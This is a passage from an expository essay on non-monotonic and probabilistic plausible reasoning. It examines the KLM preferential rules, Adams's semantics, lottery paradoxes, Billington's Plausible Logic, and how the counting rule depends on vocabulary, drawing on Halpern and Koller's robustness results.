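They leave out some other rules on purpose. One is transitivity, which would let us go from A |~ B and B |~ C to A |~ C. Nautiluses are cephalopods, and cephalopods normally have no external shell, so with transitivity we could wrongly conclude that nautiluses normally have none. Given the first five rules, transitivity is equivalent to full monotonicity.

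The rule for "or" also has a possible counterexample. Suppose we read A |~ B as "if all I know is A, it is sensible to suppose B". I don't normally know whether my neighbor's alarm code is even or odd. If I knew it was even, I could reasonably suppose that someone had leaked it, and likewise if I knew it was odd. But I have always known that it is even or odd, which gives me no reason to suspect a leak. Kraus and colleagues discuss this example and answer that the premises in the first two cases are really "I *know* that the code is even" and "I *know* that the code is odd". The "or" of these premises is that I know it is even or I know it is odd, which does suggest a leak.

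### The most normal states

The six rules correspond to preferential models. A preferential model consists of a set of states, each with a truth assignment, and a partial order that makes some states more normal than others. A |~ B holds in the model if B is true in all the most normal states among those where A is true. A technical condition, which every finite model satisfies, rules out sets of states in which we can keep finding more normal ones forever.

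Two states are enough to model the cephalopod example. In the more normal state, the animal is an ordinary cephalopod without an external shell. In the other, it is a nautilus with one. We draw conclusions from the most normal state that fits what we know, so "cephalopod" |~ "no external shell". If we add that the animal is a nautilus, only the second state remains, and we conclude instead that it has an external shell. We can also conclude that cephalopods are normally not nautiluses.

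The rule for "and" holds in every such model, because if B and C are each true in all the most normal states, so is "B and C". Kraus and colleagues prove that a relation satisfies the six rules if and only if some preferential model defines it. The rules therefore fully describe what "normally" means on this reading.

They suggest one more principle, rational monotonicity: if A |~ C, and it is not the case that A |~ "not B", then "A and B" |~ C. So we should withdraw a conclusion only when we learn something we expected to be false. Suppose we expect a party to be great, but not if Peter comes. Then we must expect Peter to stay away, because otherwise his arrival should not change our view of the party.

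*What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (Lehmann and Magidor, 1992) proves that rational monotonicity holds exactly when the states are ranked by normality, with ties allowed. Unlike the six rules, rational monotonicity depends on the absence of an assertion, so we cannot apply it step by step to a list of assertions.

This matters for irrelevant information, which Van Horn covers with R3. From the single assertion that cephalopods normally have no external shell, the six rules do not let us conclude that cephalopods in the Pacific normally have none, because some preferential models of the assertion make Pacific cephalopods an exception. Lehmann and Magidor prove that accepting whatever holds in every model whose states fall into levels yields exactly the same conclusions as the six rules. They propose instead using one particular relation, the rational closure, which treats every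 state as being as normal as the assertions allow. It gives the expected conclusion about Pacific cephalopods. However, exceptional classes inherit no general expectations under it. If we add that cephalopods normally eat crabs, the rational closure does not let us expect this of nautiluses, because their shells already make them exceptional.

### Probabilities arbitrarily close to 1

Adams had reached the same rules from probability. He took "if A, then B" to mean that the probability of B given A is very high, without saying how high. On his account, an inference is valid if we can bring the probability of the conclusion as close to 1 as we like by bringing the probabilities of the premises close enough to 1. Lehmann and Magidor give a new proof of Adams's result that the valid inferences are those that follow from the six rules.

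The proof that the rules are valid uses the earlier bound, by which uncertainties at most add up. If the uncertainty of A |~ B is one minus the probability of B given A, each rule obeys this bound:

- For "and", "B and C" can be false only if B is false or C is false.
- For cut, C can be false only if B is false, or if B is true and C is false anyway.
- For "or", C can be false only in a case where A is true and C false, or in one where B is true and C false.
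- For cautious monotonicity, if the uncertainties of A |~ B and A |~ C are u and v, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most v/(1 − u). This is no more than u + v as long as u + v is at most 1, and no uncertainty can exceed 1.

We can therefore get as close to certainty as we like by starting with better premises.

This also answers the lottery paradox. In the three-ticket lottery, the uncertainties of "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and "ticket 3 loses" always add up to 1. They cannot all come close to zero, so we cannot accept all three statements. Since nothing distinguishes the tickets, we should accept none of them. The same holds for Kyburg's larger lottery, because each ticket's probability of losing is still a fixed number that we cannot push towards 1.

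Preferential models give the same result. If each ticket wins in some most normal state, we can accept only what the premise entails. If we make a win for ticket 3 less normal than a win for either of the others, we can accept "ticket 3 loses", but then we treat the tickets differently. Lehmann and Magidor also use probabilities that differ from 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number. The relations defined this way are exactly those that satisfy the six rules and rational monotonicity. "And" holds because the sum of two infinitesimals is still infinitesimal. But one in a thousand is not infinitesimal, so we cannot accept that a ticket with that chance of winning will lose.

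Hardly any everyday generalization qualifies under this answer. Cephalopods without external shells make up a fixed share of all cephalopods, just as losing tickets make up a fixed share of a lottery. If we knew that one cephalopod in a thousand is a nautilus, Adams's reading, taken literally, would stop us from accepting that Nancy has no external shell. A practical compromise is to use the six rules for rough generalizations and track the sum of the uncertainties.

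### Billington's case against conjunction

Billington (2017), in *Principles and Examples of Plausible Reasoning and Propositional Plausible Logic*, takes "probably" to mean more likely than not, even in a small lottery. He set out principles for any logic that reasons this way, and revised them in *Principles of logics for plausible reasoning* (*Journal of Logic and Computation*, 2024, in an issue dated October 2025). The 2026 preprint has seventeen principles, of which fourteen are "necessary", meaning that a logic that violates any of them does not do plausible reasoning, and three are only desirable.

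Several of the necessary principles are about information. A logic has to distinguish facts from merely plausible statements, and no conclusion may contain more information than the premises behind it. Billington includes the second principle to exclude inductive reasoning, which is what Carnap wanted from a logic of plausibility. Under the evidence principle, we can accept a statement if and only if the evidence for it sufficiently outweighs the evidence against it. This principle excludes little by itself, because each logic may decide what counts as evidence and what "sufficiently" means.

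In the three-ticket lottery, each ticket probably loses, but "tickets 1 and 2 both lose" is equivalent to "ticket 3 wins", which is unlikely. A logic of plausible reasoning must therefore not accept every conjunction of plausible statements. Billington keeps a weaker rule that lets us join a plausible statement to a fact, since the conjunction is then true whenever the plausible statement is. He also keeps right weakening, by which any statement entailed by a plausible statement together with the facts is plausible too.

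Conjunction usually guarantees that our conclusions are consistent. Without it, Billington still requires any two conclusions to be compatible with each other and the facts. Suppose we accept f and g although the facts rule out both being true. Then the facts and f entail "not g", so by right weakening we must also accept "not g", but g and "not g" cannot both be likely.

This argument fails for three conclusions. In the lottery, "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and "ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins" each have a probability of 2/3. Any two of them can be true together, but all three cannot. Billington therefore requires a logic that can prove "or" statements to be able to accept three statements that cannot all be true.

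This last principle depends on a very low threshold for acceptance. If we accept only statements with a probability above 2/3, the uncertainties of any three add up to less than 1, so all three can be true together. A threshold of 0.9 guarantees the same for any ten statements, but larger lotteries still lead to Kyburg's contradiction.

### Seven tickets against the "or" rule

Billington also rejects the rule for "or", using a lottery with seven tickets as an example. Let C be the statement that ticket 5, 6 or 7 wins. At the start, C has a probability of 3/7, so it is unlikely.

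1. Suppose we learn that tickets 1 and 2 have lost. Five tickets remain, and three of them make C true, so C now has a probability of 3/5.
2. Suppose instead that we learn that tickets 3 and 4 have lost. Again five tickets remain, and C has a probability of 3/5.
3. Now suppose we learn only that one or the other is the case: tickets 1 and 2 have lost, or tickets 3 and 4 have. We knew this already, because only one ticket can win, and if it is ticket 1 or 2, then tickets 3 and 4 lose. C still has a probability of 3/7.

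C is therefore likely given either premise but unlikely given their disjunction. The premises share the three cases in which C is true, and each has two cases of its own in which C is false. Their disjunction covers all seven cases, and C is true in only three of them.

The example is consistent with Adams, because the two uncertainties of 2/5 add up to 4/5, and the conclusion's uncertainty of 4/7 is within that bound. The example cannot arise if the premises cannot both be true, because the probability given their "or" is then a weighted average of the two original probabilities. So one common form of reasoning by cases remains valid: if C is likely given "A and B" and also given "A and not B", it is likely given A.

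### More likely than not

The plainest way to make Billington's reading precise is to let A |~ B mean that B has a probability above one half given A. Reflexivity, left logical equivalence and right weakening hold on this reading, since a statement is never less probable than one that entails it. The other rules fail, and small lotteries in which all tickets have equal chances are enough to show it:

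| Rule | Tickets | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| And | 3 | "Ticket 1 loses" and "ticket 2 loses" each have probability 2/3, but together 1/3 |
| Cautious monotonicity | 3 | Both statements start at 2/3, but once ticket 1 has lost, "ticket 2 loses" falls to 1/2 |
| Cut | 5 | "1, 2 or 3 wins" has 3/5, and given that, "1 or 2 wins" has 2/3, but from the start it has only 2/5 |
| Or | 7 | Two premises each give 3/5, but their "or" gives 3/7 |
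| Rational monotonicity | 5 | "1, 2 or 3 wins" has 3/5, and we don't expect 3, 4 and 5 all to lose, but if one of them wins, it has 1/3 |

Raising the threshold from one half to 0.99 does not make these rules valid, because larger lotteries give the same kind of counterexample. Kraus and colleagues noted in 1990 that cut and cautious monotonicity fail if we read "normally" as a probability above some fixed number below 1. They regarded this as a feature of one interpretation, not as a reason to give up the rules. Billington does take it as a reason to give them up, and cites work by the philosophers James Hawthorne and David Makinson on which rules hold for probabilities. Hawthorne and Makinson found that "and" does not hold, and proposed a weaker rule that Billington considers close to his own.

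### Plausible Logic

Billington had a logic of this kind long before he had the principles. According to *A Plausible Logic which Detects Loops*, he introduced Plausible Logic in the late 1990s, basing it on Donald Nute's Defeasible Logic from the late 1980s. Its current form has facts, three kinds of rules, and a priority relation that says which of two rules matters more:

- A strict rule has no exceptions: "if it is a nautilus, it is a cephalopod".
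- A defeasible rule allows exceptions: "if it is a cephalopod, it usually has no external shell".
- A warning rule only blocks a conclusion: "if a quail is scared, it might fly". This is not enough to conclude that the quail probably flies, but it stops us from concluding that it probably doesn't.

To accept a statement that is not a fact, we need a strict or defeasible rule that supports it, and we need to accept that rule's conditions. We also have to defeat every rule that counts against the statement, either with a supporting rule of higher priority or by showing that we cannot establish the opposing rule's conditions.

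Cephalopods are molluscs, so we can add to the example of Nancy the cephalopod the rule that molluscs usually have external shells. The cephalopod rule supports "no external shell". The mollusc rule counts against it, but the cephalopod rule has priority because it is more specific. The rule that nautiluses have external shells also counts against it, but nothing shows that Nancy is a nautilus, so we can accept that she has no external shell. If we learn that she is a nautilus, it becomes a fact that she has one.

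In the three-ticket lottery, Billington adds a defeasible rule for each statement like "ticket 1 loses" and each statement like "ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins". The logic then lets us accept each of these but not "ticket 1 loses and ticket 2 loses". No defeasible rule supports that conjunction directly, and the strict rules that support it have conditions we could establish only by already accepting it. Billington had to write in the judgment that each ticket probably loses, whereas the counting rule lets us derive it from the fact that exactly one ticket wins.

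A rule with several conditions can have the same effect as the conjunction rule, because we can apply it once we have accepted each condition separately. Suppose we add the defeasible rule "if ticket 1 loses and ticket 2 loses, the owner of ticket 3 celebrates", with the two parts as separate conditions. We can accept each part, so we can accept that the owner of ticket 3 will probably celebrate, although ticket 3 wins only one time in three. To avoid this, we have to write the two parts as a single condition.

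Billington himself points out that chains of rules have a similar problem. Suppose we draw one of the numbers 1 to 4 at random. The number is usually in {2, 3, 4}, with probability 3/4, and a number in that set is usually in {3, 4, 5}, with probability 2/3. Chaining the two rules suggests that our number is probably in {3, 4, 5}, but the probability of this is only 1/2. Billington recommends adding a warning rule to block the chain. The person writing the rules then has to notice when a chain's conclusion is no longer probable, although the logic is meant for people who have no probabilities.

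### Two standards of proof

Billington also requires a logic to offer more than one method of proof, because people reasonably draw different conclusions when the evidence is in dispute. The following criminal case adapts his example, which uses letters. A fingerprint suggests that the defendant committed a burglary. If the defendant was abroad that night, that suggests he did not commit it. An airline record suggests that he was abroad, but a bank card payment in the town suggests that he was not.

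The airline record and the payment cancel out, so we cannot say whether the defendant was abroad. Under the civil standard, "balance of probabilities", the doubtful alibi is weaker than the fingerprint, so we conclude that the defendant did it. Under the criminal standard, "beyond reasonable doubt", the defendant may have been abroad, so we draw no conclusion. Billington calls the first method ambiguity blocking, because the doubt about the alibi does not carry over to the question of guilt, and the second ambiguity propagating. The second, more cautious method is appropriate when a wrong conclusion would do more harm than a right one would do good.

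Plausible Logic has eight proof methods. One proves only facts, four are for plausible statements, and the other three help to assess the evidence against a statement. The first five form a series from most to least cautious. This ordering is an advantage because two methods in the series can never give us conclusions that we have no way to choose between.

But the legal names overstate how strict the methods are. In the lottery, even the most cautious method for plausible statements lets us accept that ticket 1 loses, although its chance of losing is only two in three, which no court would call beyond reasonable doubt. The method is cautious about conflicts between pieces of evidence, but not about how weak each piece is. A simpler way to get two standards is to set two thresholds on one probability, but this requires the numbers that Billington wants to do without.

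### Do the older logics fail?

In 2017, Billington surveyed the best-known non-monotonic logics and concluded that all of them violate his principles. Four were especially prominent:

- Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, has rules like "if it is a bird, and nothing we have concluded implies that it can't fly, conclude that it flies".
- Circumscription assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal.
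- Autoepistemic logic lets us draw conclusions from what we do *not* believe.
- Answer set programming represents knowledge as a program of rules and finds the sets of conclusions that fit it.

Billington objects that all four accept the conjunction of any two conclusions, that their conclusions are always consistent with one another unless they include every statement, and that they offer only the cautious treatment of disputed evidence.

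In default logic, we can represent the lottery with the fact that exactly one of the three tickets wins and a default rule for each ticket that it loses unless we have concluded otherwise. We can apply the rule to tickets 1 and 2, but then ticket 3 must win, so we can't apply the rule to it. Starting with other tickets gives two more sets of conclusions, one in which ticket 1 wins and one in which ticket 2 wins. If we accept only what all three sets share, we are left with what the fact already entails. If we choose one set, we pick a winner for no reason. Either way, we can't conclude that each ticket probably loses.

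Billington also tested Judea Pearl's System Z, which is essentially the rational closure. It can represent the rules for the lottery but classifies them as inconsistent, so it gives no conclusions. On Adams's reading, this is the right response, because the three statements "normally, ticket 1 loses", "normally, ticket 2 loses" and "normally, ticket 3 loses" cannot all be true.

Billington's survey is therefore accurate about how these logics behave, but calling this behavior a failure assumes that "normally" means "more likely than not". Someone who uses default logic to build one coherent picture of a situation wants the conclusions to be true together. Kraus and colleagues also find fault with three of the four, for a different reason. "Penguins normally fly" is false, but "normally, a bird is either not a penguin or it flies" is true, because birds normally fly. The second sentence should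 be the weaker one, but in circumscription the natural translations of the two are logically equivalent. Autoepistemic logic and default logic distinguish them, but the second is always the stronger in autoepistemic logic and sometimes the stronger in default logic.

There is also reason for caution about the principles, because Billington designed the logic that satisfies them. This makes it less surprising that his logic passes and the others fail. The requirement of several proof methods, for instance, describes a feature that his family of logics has and most others lack. The list has also changed since 2017, when it included the principle that whatever is true is usually true. By 2026, Billington had replaced that principle because he saw nothing wrong with a method that proves only plausible statements. He had also weakened a principle about whether a method always reaches a verdict,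 and added another to make up for it. The seven-ticket example, which was an argument against other logics in 2017, now supports a principle of its own.

The 2017 preprint contains proofs that its logic met every principle then on the list, so those principles don't contradict one another. Van Horn's counting rule showed the same for his four requirements. The 2026 logic goes beyond propositional logic and misses two of the three desirable principles. Billington leaves its proofs to a forthcoming book, and their absence matters because the definitions are intricate. He credits a colleague with finding two mistakes in one of his examples, which eventually led him to add a new proof method.

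More importantly, Kraus and colleagues prove that their rules describe exactly the preferential models, and Van Horn proves that only the counting rule meets his requirements, but Billington has no comparable theorem. He hopes that his principles characterize plausible reasoning, and says that he knows of no other logic that satisfies them all. But a much simpler method comes close. If we use the counting rule and accept every statement that is true in more than half of the cases, we meet at least ten of the fourteen necessary principles, including all those about "and", "or" and consistency. The other four concern how a logic represents and weighs evidence, and how many methods of proof it has.

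### When the conclusions have to hold together

Whether we need the conjunction rule depends partly on how we use our conclusions. An insurer who sells separate policies can treat each statement "this house will not burn down this year" as probable without ever assuming that no house will burn. Someone planning a journey needs the train to be on time, the connection to run and the hotel to have a room, all on the same day. If each has a probability of 0.9, the plan works with a probability of at least 0.7. If each has a probability of 0.6, the probability that the plan works can be as low as 0, and it is about 0.2 if the three are independent.

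The rule for "and" lets the traveler rely on the whole plan in both cases. Billington's principles never allow this just because each part is probable, even if each part has a probability of 0.999. The sensible answer depends on how many statements we combine and how uncertain each one is, and a logic that records only "probably" omits both.

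## Whether the choice of vocabulary should matter

Van Horn defends R2 and R3 by pointing out that definitions and unrelated premises never change what follows in the old vocabulary. The same is true of every conservative extension, but some of them change the plausibilities that the counting rule assigns to sentences in that vocabulary. Van Horn therefore has to accept that plausibility sometimes depends on things that make no difference to entailment, which weakens his case against critics who reject R2 or R3.

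### Additions that entail nothing new

Suppose we add a formula Y, which contains new symbols, to a premise X. The addition is a conservative extension if every truth assignment that satisfies X extends to at least one that also satisfies Y. Otherwise, the enlarged premise would rule out an assignment that X allows, which would be a new conclusion in the old vocabulary.

If we treat plausibility like entailment here, we get a broader requirement: *if adding Y to X is a conservative extension over the symbols in A and X, then A | X = A | Y and X.* Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, call the corresponding property of probabilistic reasoning robustness. R2 and R3 are special cases of the requirement. One of Van Horn's arguments for them is that definitions and unrelated premises leave the implication ordering of the old statements unchanged. But every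 conservative extension leaves that ordering unchanged, because "if A then B" is itself a statement in the old symbols.

The counting rule is not robust. Let r now stand for "the ball is red". With nothing known, r is true in one of two cases, so its value is 1/2. We then introduce b for "the ball is blue" and g for "the ball is green", and add that exactly one of r, b and g is true. Nothing new follows about r, since the ball may still be red or not. But r is now true in one of three cases, so its value falls to 1/3.

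Shafer's example of life around Sirius has the same form. "If there is life, there are planets" does not settle whether there is life, but it lowers the probability of life from 1/2 to 1/3.

### Why robustness conflicts with the ordering requirement

No other rule can avoid this problem while keeping R1 and R4. If a function satisfies R1 and is robust, it gives the same value to s1 and to "s1 or s2" in the three-ticket lottery:

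1. We start with r and a premise that contains no information, such as "r or not r". We add that exactly one of s1, s2 and s3 is true, and that r is true if and only if s1 is. The statement r can still be true or false, so by robustness its value stays the same.
2. Given the enlarged premise, r and s1 are equivalent, so by R1 they have the same value.
3. The symbol r now does no work except in its own definition, so by R2 we can drop it. In the lottery, s1 therefore has the value that r had when we knew nothing.
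4. We repeat the steps with r defined as "s1 or s2". This statement also has the value that r had when we knew nothing.

R4 requires s1 to have a lower value than "s1 or s2", so we have to give up R1, R4 or robustness.

The argument works for any lottery. Suppose exactly one of t1 to tn is true, and let r mean "one of t1 to tm is true". If 0 < m < n, r can be true or false, so winning with m of n tickets has the same value for all such m and n. R1 and R2 turn every query into a statement of this kind, so all undecided queries have the same value. This leaves only the three-valued function that was too coarse for the lottery, or an even coarser one.

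Anyone who accepts R1 and R4 must therefore let some additions change the credibility of a statement even though they imply nothing new in the old vocabulary. This includes everyone who uses ordinary probabilities and gives each open possibility a positive probability. Someone who rejects R2, for example by making each symbol true with probability 0.9, accepts more such changes than Van Horn does, but Van Horn accepts some too.

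### Equal and unequal splitting

The counting rule ignores an addition exactly when it splits every old case into the same number of new ones. Here are some conservative additions to a premise that contains no information about r:

| Added to the premise | Cases with r true | Cases with r false | Value of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| s if and only if r | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Exactly one of u1, u2, u3 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
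| Exactly one of r, b, g | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Exactly one of b, g, v, w; r if and only if "v or w" | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Exactly one of t1 to t4; r if and only if "t1 or t2 or t3" | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |

R2 covers the definition of s, and R3 covers the lottery with u1, u2 and u3. The fifth addition is neither a definition of a new symbol nor an unrelated premise. If v and w stand for "scarlet" and "crimson", it divides red balls into two shades, just as it divides the others into blue and green. The value of r stays at 1/2 because both old cases split in two. If the old cases split into different numbers of new cases, the share of at least one of them changes.

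Entailment depends only on whether each old case has at least one extension, not on how many it has. So we can't justify distinguishing equal from unequal splitting by appealing to entailment.

There are other reasons for drawing the line there. A definition doesn't let us say anything new, because we can translate any statement containing the new symbol into one without it. An unrelated premise does introduce new distinctions, but doesn't connect them to the old ones. The sentence about blue and green, by contrast, introduces a new distinction and applies it only to balls that aren't red. These are good reasons for accepting R2 and R3, but they concern the relation between the two vocabularies, so they go beyond Van Horn's argument that he is only preserving properties that entailment already has.

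### The paradoxes of indifference

The color example is a version of the standard objection to the principle of indifference. *Resurrecting Logical Probability* illustrates it with an urn of white, red and blue balls. We can argue that a drawn ball is white with probability 1/3, because there are three colors, or with probability 1/2, because it is either white or not. Critics conclude that such initial probabilities either don't exist or are up to the investigator.

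In the water and wine paradox, named after Richard von Mises, the counting rule's answer depends on which ratio we use to describe a mixture. Suppose a jug contains wine and water, and we know only that there is at most three times as much of one as of the other. We want the probability that there is at most twice as much wine as water. The ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3. If we divide this range into eight equal parts and use a symbol for each, the statement is true in five of them, so the counting rule gives 5/8. The ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3. If we use that ratio instead and divide its range into sixteen equal parts, the statement is true in all but the first, so the counting rule gives 15/16. Van Horn's result about changes of variables doesn't apply here, because the parts of the two ranges don't correspond one to one.

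Halpern and Koller apply the method of maximum entropy to two vocabularies. With only the symbol "colorful", an object is colorful with probability 1/2. If the symbols are "red", "blue" and "green", with no restrictions, and "colorful" means that at least one of them applies, the probability is 7/8. The sentence linking the two vocabularies has the form of a definition of "colorful". By R2, adding it doesn't change the answer to any query about red, blue or green. But if we start with "colorful" and the other three symbols are new, adding the same sentence raises the probability that an object is colorful from 1/2 to 7/8. R2 doesn't forbid this, because the defined symbol isn't new.

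In the other example, we know that half of all birds fly. With the symbols "bird" and "flies", maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird. With "bird" and "flying bird", it gives 2/3, because this vocabulary only distinguishes flying from non-flying things when they are birds.

### What Halpern and Koller proved

Halpern and Koller asked whether any method of probabilistic reasoning could avoid this dependence on vocabulary. They considered procedures that start from a premise about probabilities, such as "A has a probability of at least 0.9". A procedure selects from the probability functions that satisfy the premise, and we accept whatever holds for all the selected functions. Maximum entropy selects the function with the highest entropy, and entailment corresponds to selecting all of them.

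An addition to the premise is conservative here if it allows the same probability functions over the old vocabulary as before. A procedure is robust if no conservative addition changes its conclusions about the old vocabulary. Halpern and Koller prove that every robust procedure is "essentially entailment". If a robust procedure yields the conclusion that a probability lies strictly between two numbers, the premise entails that the probability lies between them or equals one of them.

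The theorem assumes that one procedure covers a whole family of problems, and that the family also contains the combination of any two of its problems. It makes three further assumptions about the premises that the procedure can handle:

- It can handle any premise that puts the probability of a statement between two given bounds.
- If it can handle a premise in one problem, it can handle the same premise in a larger problem that includes the first.
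- If it can handle two premises, it can handle their conjunction.

Representation independence is weaker. It requires the same conclusions after any translation into another vocabulary that preserves "not" and "or" and preserves entailment in both directions. We may translate "colorful" as "red or blue or green", but we may not translate two unrelated symbols as the same symbol, because that would make them equivalent.

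A representation-independent procedure can still draw conclusions that its premises don't entail. For example, Halpern and Koller describe a procedure that strengthens "the probability is at least 1/4" to "at least 1/3" and otherwise adds nothing. It is representation independent, at least for finite problems. An earlier version of their paper claimed a stronger theorem, which Manfred Jaeger showed to be incorrect.

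Van Horn's premises contain no probabilities, however, and for such premises even representation independence is too strong a requirement. A procedure that satisfies it can conclude only that a statement has probability 1, that it has probability 0, or that its probability is strictly between 0 and 1. These answers correspond to the values of the three-valued function.

The color example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose that, with nothing known, a procedure gives "colorful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. Let an object be exactly one of red, blue, green and colorless. We can translate "colorful" as "red", as "blue" or as "green", so each of these has probability α. We can also translate it as "red or blue or green", so that has probability α too. But the three colors exclude one another, so the probability of "red or blue or green" must be 3α, which cannot equal α because α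 is positive.

Representation independence also conflicts with treating statements that share no symbols as independent in any procedure that can handle premises with given bounds. Maximum entropy and the counting rule are still invariant under equal splitting, meaning they give the same results after any translation that turns each old case into the same number of new ones.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon had proposed a similar requirement in 1961, the "criterion of linguistic invariance", to defend one method of induction, but a commentator pointed out that his own method didn't satisfy it. Paris later proved that no method that always selects a single probability function can remain unaffected when we replace a symbol with a compound statement. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2000) offers a possible partial remedy. It interprets maximum entropy as a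 strategy in a game and distinguishes several ways of applying its results, which avoids the problem in many cases.

### Is the added sentence information?

Van Horn can reply that the sentence about blue and green is information. He holds that a premise tells us only that one of its cases is true, so it gives us no reason to favor any of them. If we change the premise, the cases and their probabilities may change too, and this is not paradoxical.

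Bertrand's boxes support this reply. For the second box alone, the counting rule gave probability 1/2 to a second gold coin, and adding what we know about all three boxes raised this to the correct 2/3. The addition is a conservative extension over the second box, since its other drawer may still hold either metal, but it splits the two old cases unequally. A robust system would have to ignore the other boxes, so we shouldn't want robustness in general or fault the counting rule for lacking it.

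The unequal split is harder to defend for the colors than for the boxes. With the boxes, it reflects how the coins are arranged, and we could confirm it by opening many boxes. With the colors, it reflects how many words we use for balls that aren't red. If we add that red balls are either scarlet or crimson, the probability of red goes back to 1/2, and with ten shades of red it is 10/12. We have always known that red comes in shades, so the instruction to put everything we know into the premise doesn't settle how many shades to include.

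In *What You See Is What You Get*, Paris answers an example of this kind from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. Seidenfeld distinguished fourteen ways an ordinary die can land, based on the number on top and whether it is smaller than, equal to or larger than the sum of the visible side faces. Only one of the fourteen has a 1 on top, so if all fourteen are equally probable, the probability of a 1 is 1/14 instead of 1/6.

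Paris replies that the list of fourteen leaves out the symmetry of the die. If all we knew was that a solid with fourteen numbered faces would land on one of them, 1/14 would be the sensible answer, and it would be a mistake to group the faces into six sets and treat the sets equally. If we want to include the comparison with the side faces, we should also include the same comparison for every other way of numbering the faces, which brings back 1/6.

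This answer works for the die because we know its faces are alike, but "red" and "not red" are not alike in the same way. Paris admits he has no precise test for which knowledge is relevant. He tells anyone who prefers the list of fourteen not to blame maximum entropy, because "you were the one who decided what the relevant knowledge was".

The color sentence is also ambiguous. We may have discovered that blue and green are the only alternatives to red, or we may have decided to use these words for two kinds of ball that aren't red. In the second case we have learned nothing about the ball, and r should keep the value 1/2. But Van Horn's function is given the same formula in both cases. To keep r at 1/2, we can introduce a symbol u for an unrelated distinction, then define b as "not r, and u" and g as "not r, and not u". Exactly one of r, b and g still holds, but there are now four cases,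 and r is true in two of them. The same kind of repair gave Laplace's answer to d'Alembert's problem about two throws of a coin. In both problems we need to know which answer is right before we can choose the formula.

### Uniformity over indivisible possibilities

Fiorillo and colleagues argue that equal probabilities are unavoidable once we have specified all the possibilities. One of their arguments is that a number measures the size of a set, and each member of the set counts equally, whether it is a mouse or an elephant, so any numerical measure of evidence must also be based on equal units. But numbers can also measure weight, and an elephant weighs far more than a mouse. Counting things equally does not show that evidence works like counting rather than weighing.

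Their other argument, which is stronger, is that we have defined a proposition adequately only if we have specified every possibility that would make it true or false. Each proposition is then an "or" of indivisible possibilities, and reason alone can't justify giving one of these more evidence than another. As under the counting rule, unequal probabilities arise only when we group the possibilities. Fiorillo and colleagues call uniformity "too obvious to prove" and assume it in their first axiom.

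They derive the list of possibilities from a model of what exists. In their view, anyone who thinks a possibility on the list can be divided is using a different model. This makes 1/2 the correct probability of red for a model with red and not red, and 1/3 for one with red, blue and green, but it doesn't determine which model to use. They also say that mentioning more propositions doesn't change a probability. This is right for an unrelated proposition, because it splits every possibility in two, but blue and green split only "not red".

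Fiorillo and colleagues recognize the problem of rival descriptions. In a model of three particles that form a triangle, giving every value of one angle equal probability makes the values of the other two unequally probable. They propose treating all combinations of the three angles equally, but the result then depends on whether the angles are measured at the triangle's corners or at its center. They expect a symmetry of the triangle to settle the matter but leave the demonstration to future work.

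They compare the situation to people who can see in only one dimension and measure the same distance along different lines. The measurements would conflict until someone discovered how to combine them. The comparison helps show what a solution would achieve, but there is no general method yet for finding the correct list.

*Against Self-Location* (2024) discusses people who don't know which of several similar observers they are, and a principle that tells them to treat these possibilities equally. It argues that specifying which possibilities to treat equally is not an advantage of the principle, as one defense claims, unless we have a reason to think that this particular list is the uniquely compelling one. The same is true of truth assignments. Van Horn's theorem usefully specifies the cases exactly, but this doesn't show that we have described the world with the right symbols.

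### Leaving the probabilities open

Subjective Bayesians deny that there has to be a right vocabulary. They think logic and the laws of probability constrain our degrees of belief but don't determine them, so two people with the same information may reasonably disagree. *The Principles of Probability* also allows such disagreement. It calls indifference a natural requirement but doesn't include it among the rules of inductive logic, partly because modern probability theory doesn't require it.

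A subjective Bayesian can adopt a new vocabulary without difficulty. Someone who gives red a probability of 1/2 and then adopts the words "blue" and "green" can divide the other half between them in any proportion. More generally, Halpern and Koller prove that for every permitted translation, each probability function in the old vocabulary matches at least one in the new.

Subjective Bayesians are not robust reasoners either. If they already have degrees of belief about r, b and g, learning that exactly one of the three is true leaves the probability of r unchanged only if that fact was as probable given r as given "not r". Under the counting rule, these probabilities are 1/4 and 1/2, so r becomes less probable. But a subjective Bayesian can start with other probabilities, and can also distinguish learning a fact from adopting a word.

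The drawback is that the information no longer determines the answer. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.9 to rolling a 6 on an unfamiliar die breaks no law of probability. Van Horn hoped to remove this freedom by using a function that depends only on the query and the premise.

Halpern and Koller propose a compromise in which we first decide which translations are reasonable. For example, we might allow "colorful" to become "red or blue or green" but not allow "red" to become "sparrow". We then work with a set of probability functions that is unaffected by these translations. The more translations we allow, the larger the set has to be and the less we can conclude. If we allow all of them, the set includes every function that gives each open possibility a positive probability, and we can conclude only what the premises entail.

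### What would settle the question

Halpern and Koller give an example that challenges anyone who defends a preferred vocabulary. Two observers describe the world in different terms because they have different sensors, perhaps one for temperature and motion and the other for color and distance. Both can talk about the distance to a tree, and neither has observed anything yet. It seems unreasonable for them to disagree about the distance just because of their sensors, or to change their estimates if they swap sensors. Yet if each uses the counting rule with a premise in their own terms, they may well disagree.

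To avoid this, we would need a reason, independent of the words we happen to use, to prefer one vocabulary. If Fiorillo and colleagues could derive a single list of possibilities for the triangle from the existence of three particles, that would be good evidence that such reasons exist. Van Horn's theorem can't provide such a reason, because his function doesn't depend on what the symbols mean.

When we can repeat a process, such as drawing balls from the urn, we can observe how often each result occurs. If our premise includes hidden symbols that let us learn from these frequencies, people who started with 1/2 and people who started with 1/3 will come to agree. We can't do this for the question of life around Sirius. Unless someone finds an independent reason to prefer one list of possibilities, subjective Bayesians are right to allow both 1/2 and 1/3.

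## Beyond finite propositional logic and perfect reasoners

Van Horn's theorem covers queries and premises with finitely many symbols and no quantifiers. It also assumes a reasoner who recognizes every logical equivalence, and a logic in which every statement is either true or false. Much real reasoning falls outside these conditions. Physicists measure quantities with infinitely many possible values, biologists propose laws about all animals of a kind, and mathematicians assess conjectures they cannot yet prove. Some logicians also deny that "A or not A" always holds.

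### Limits of finite problems

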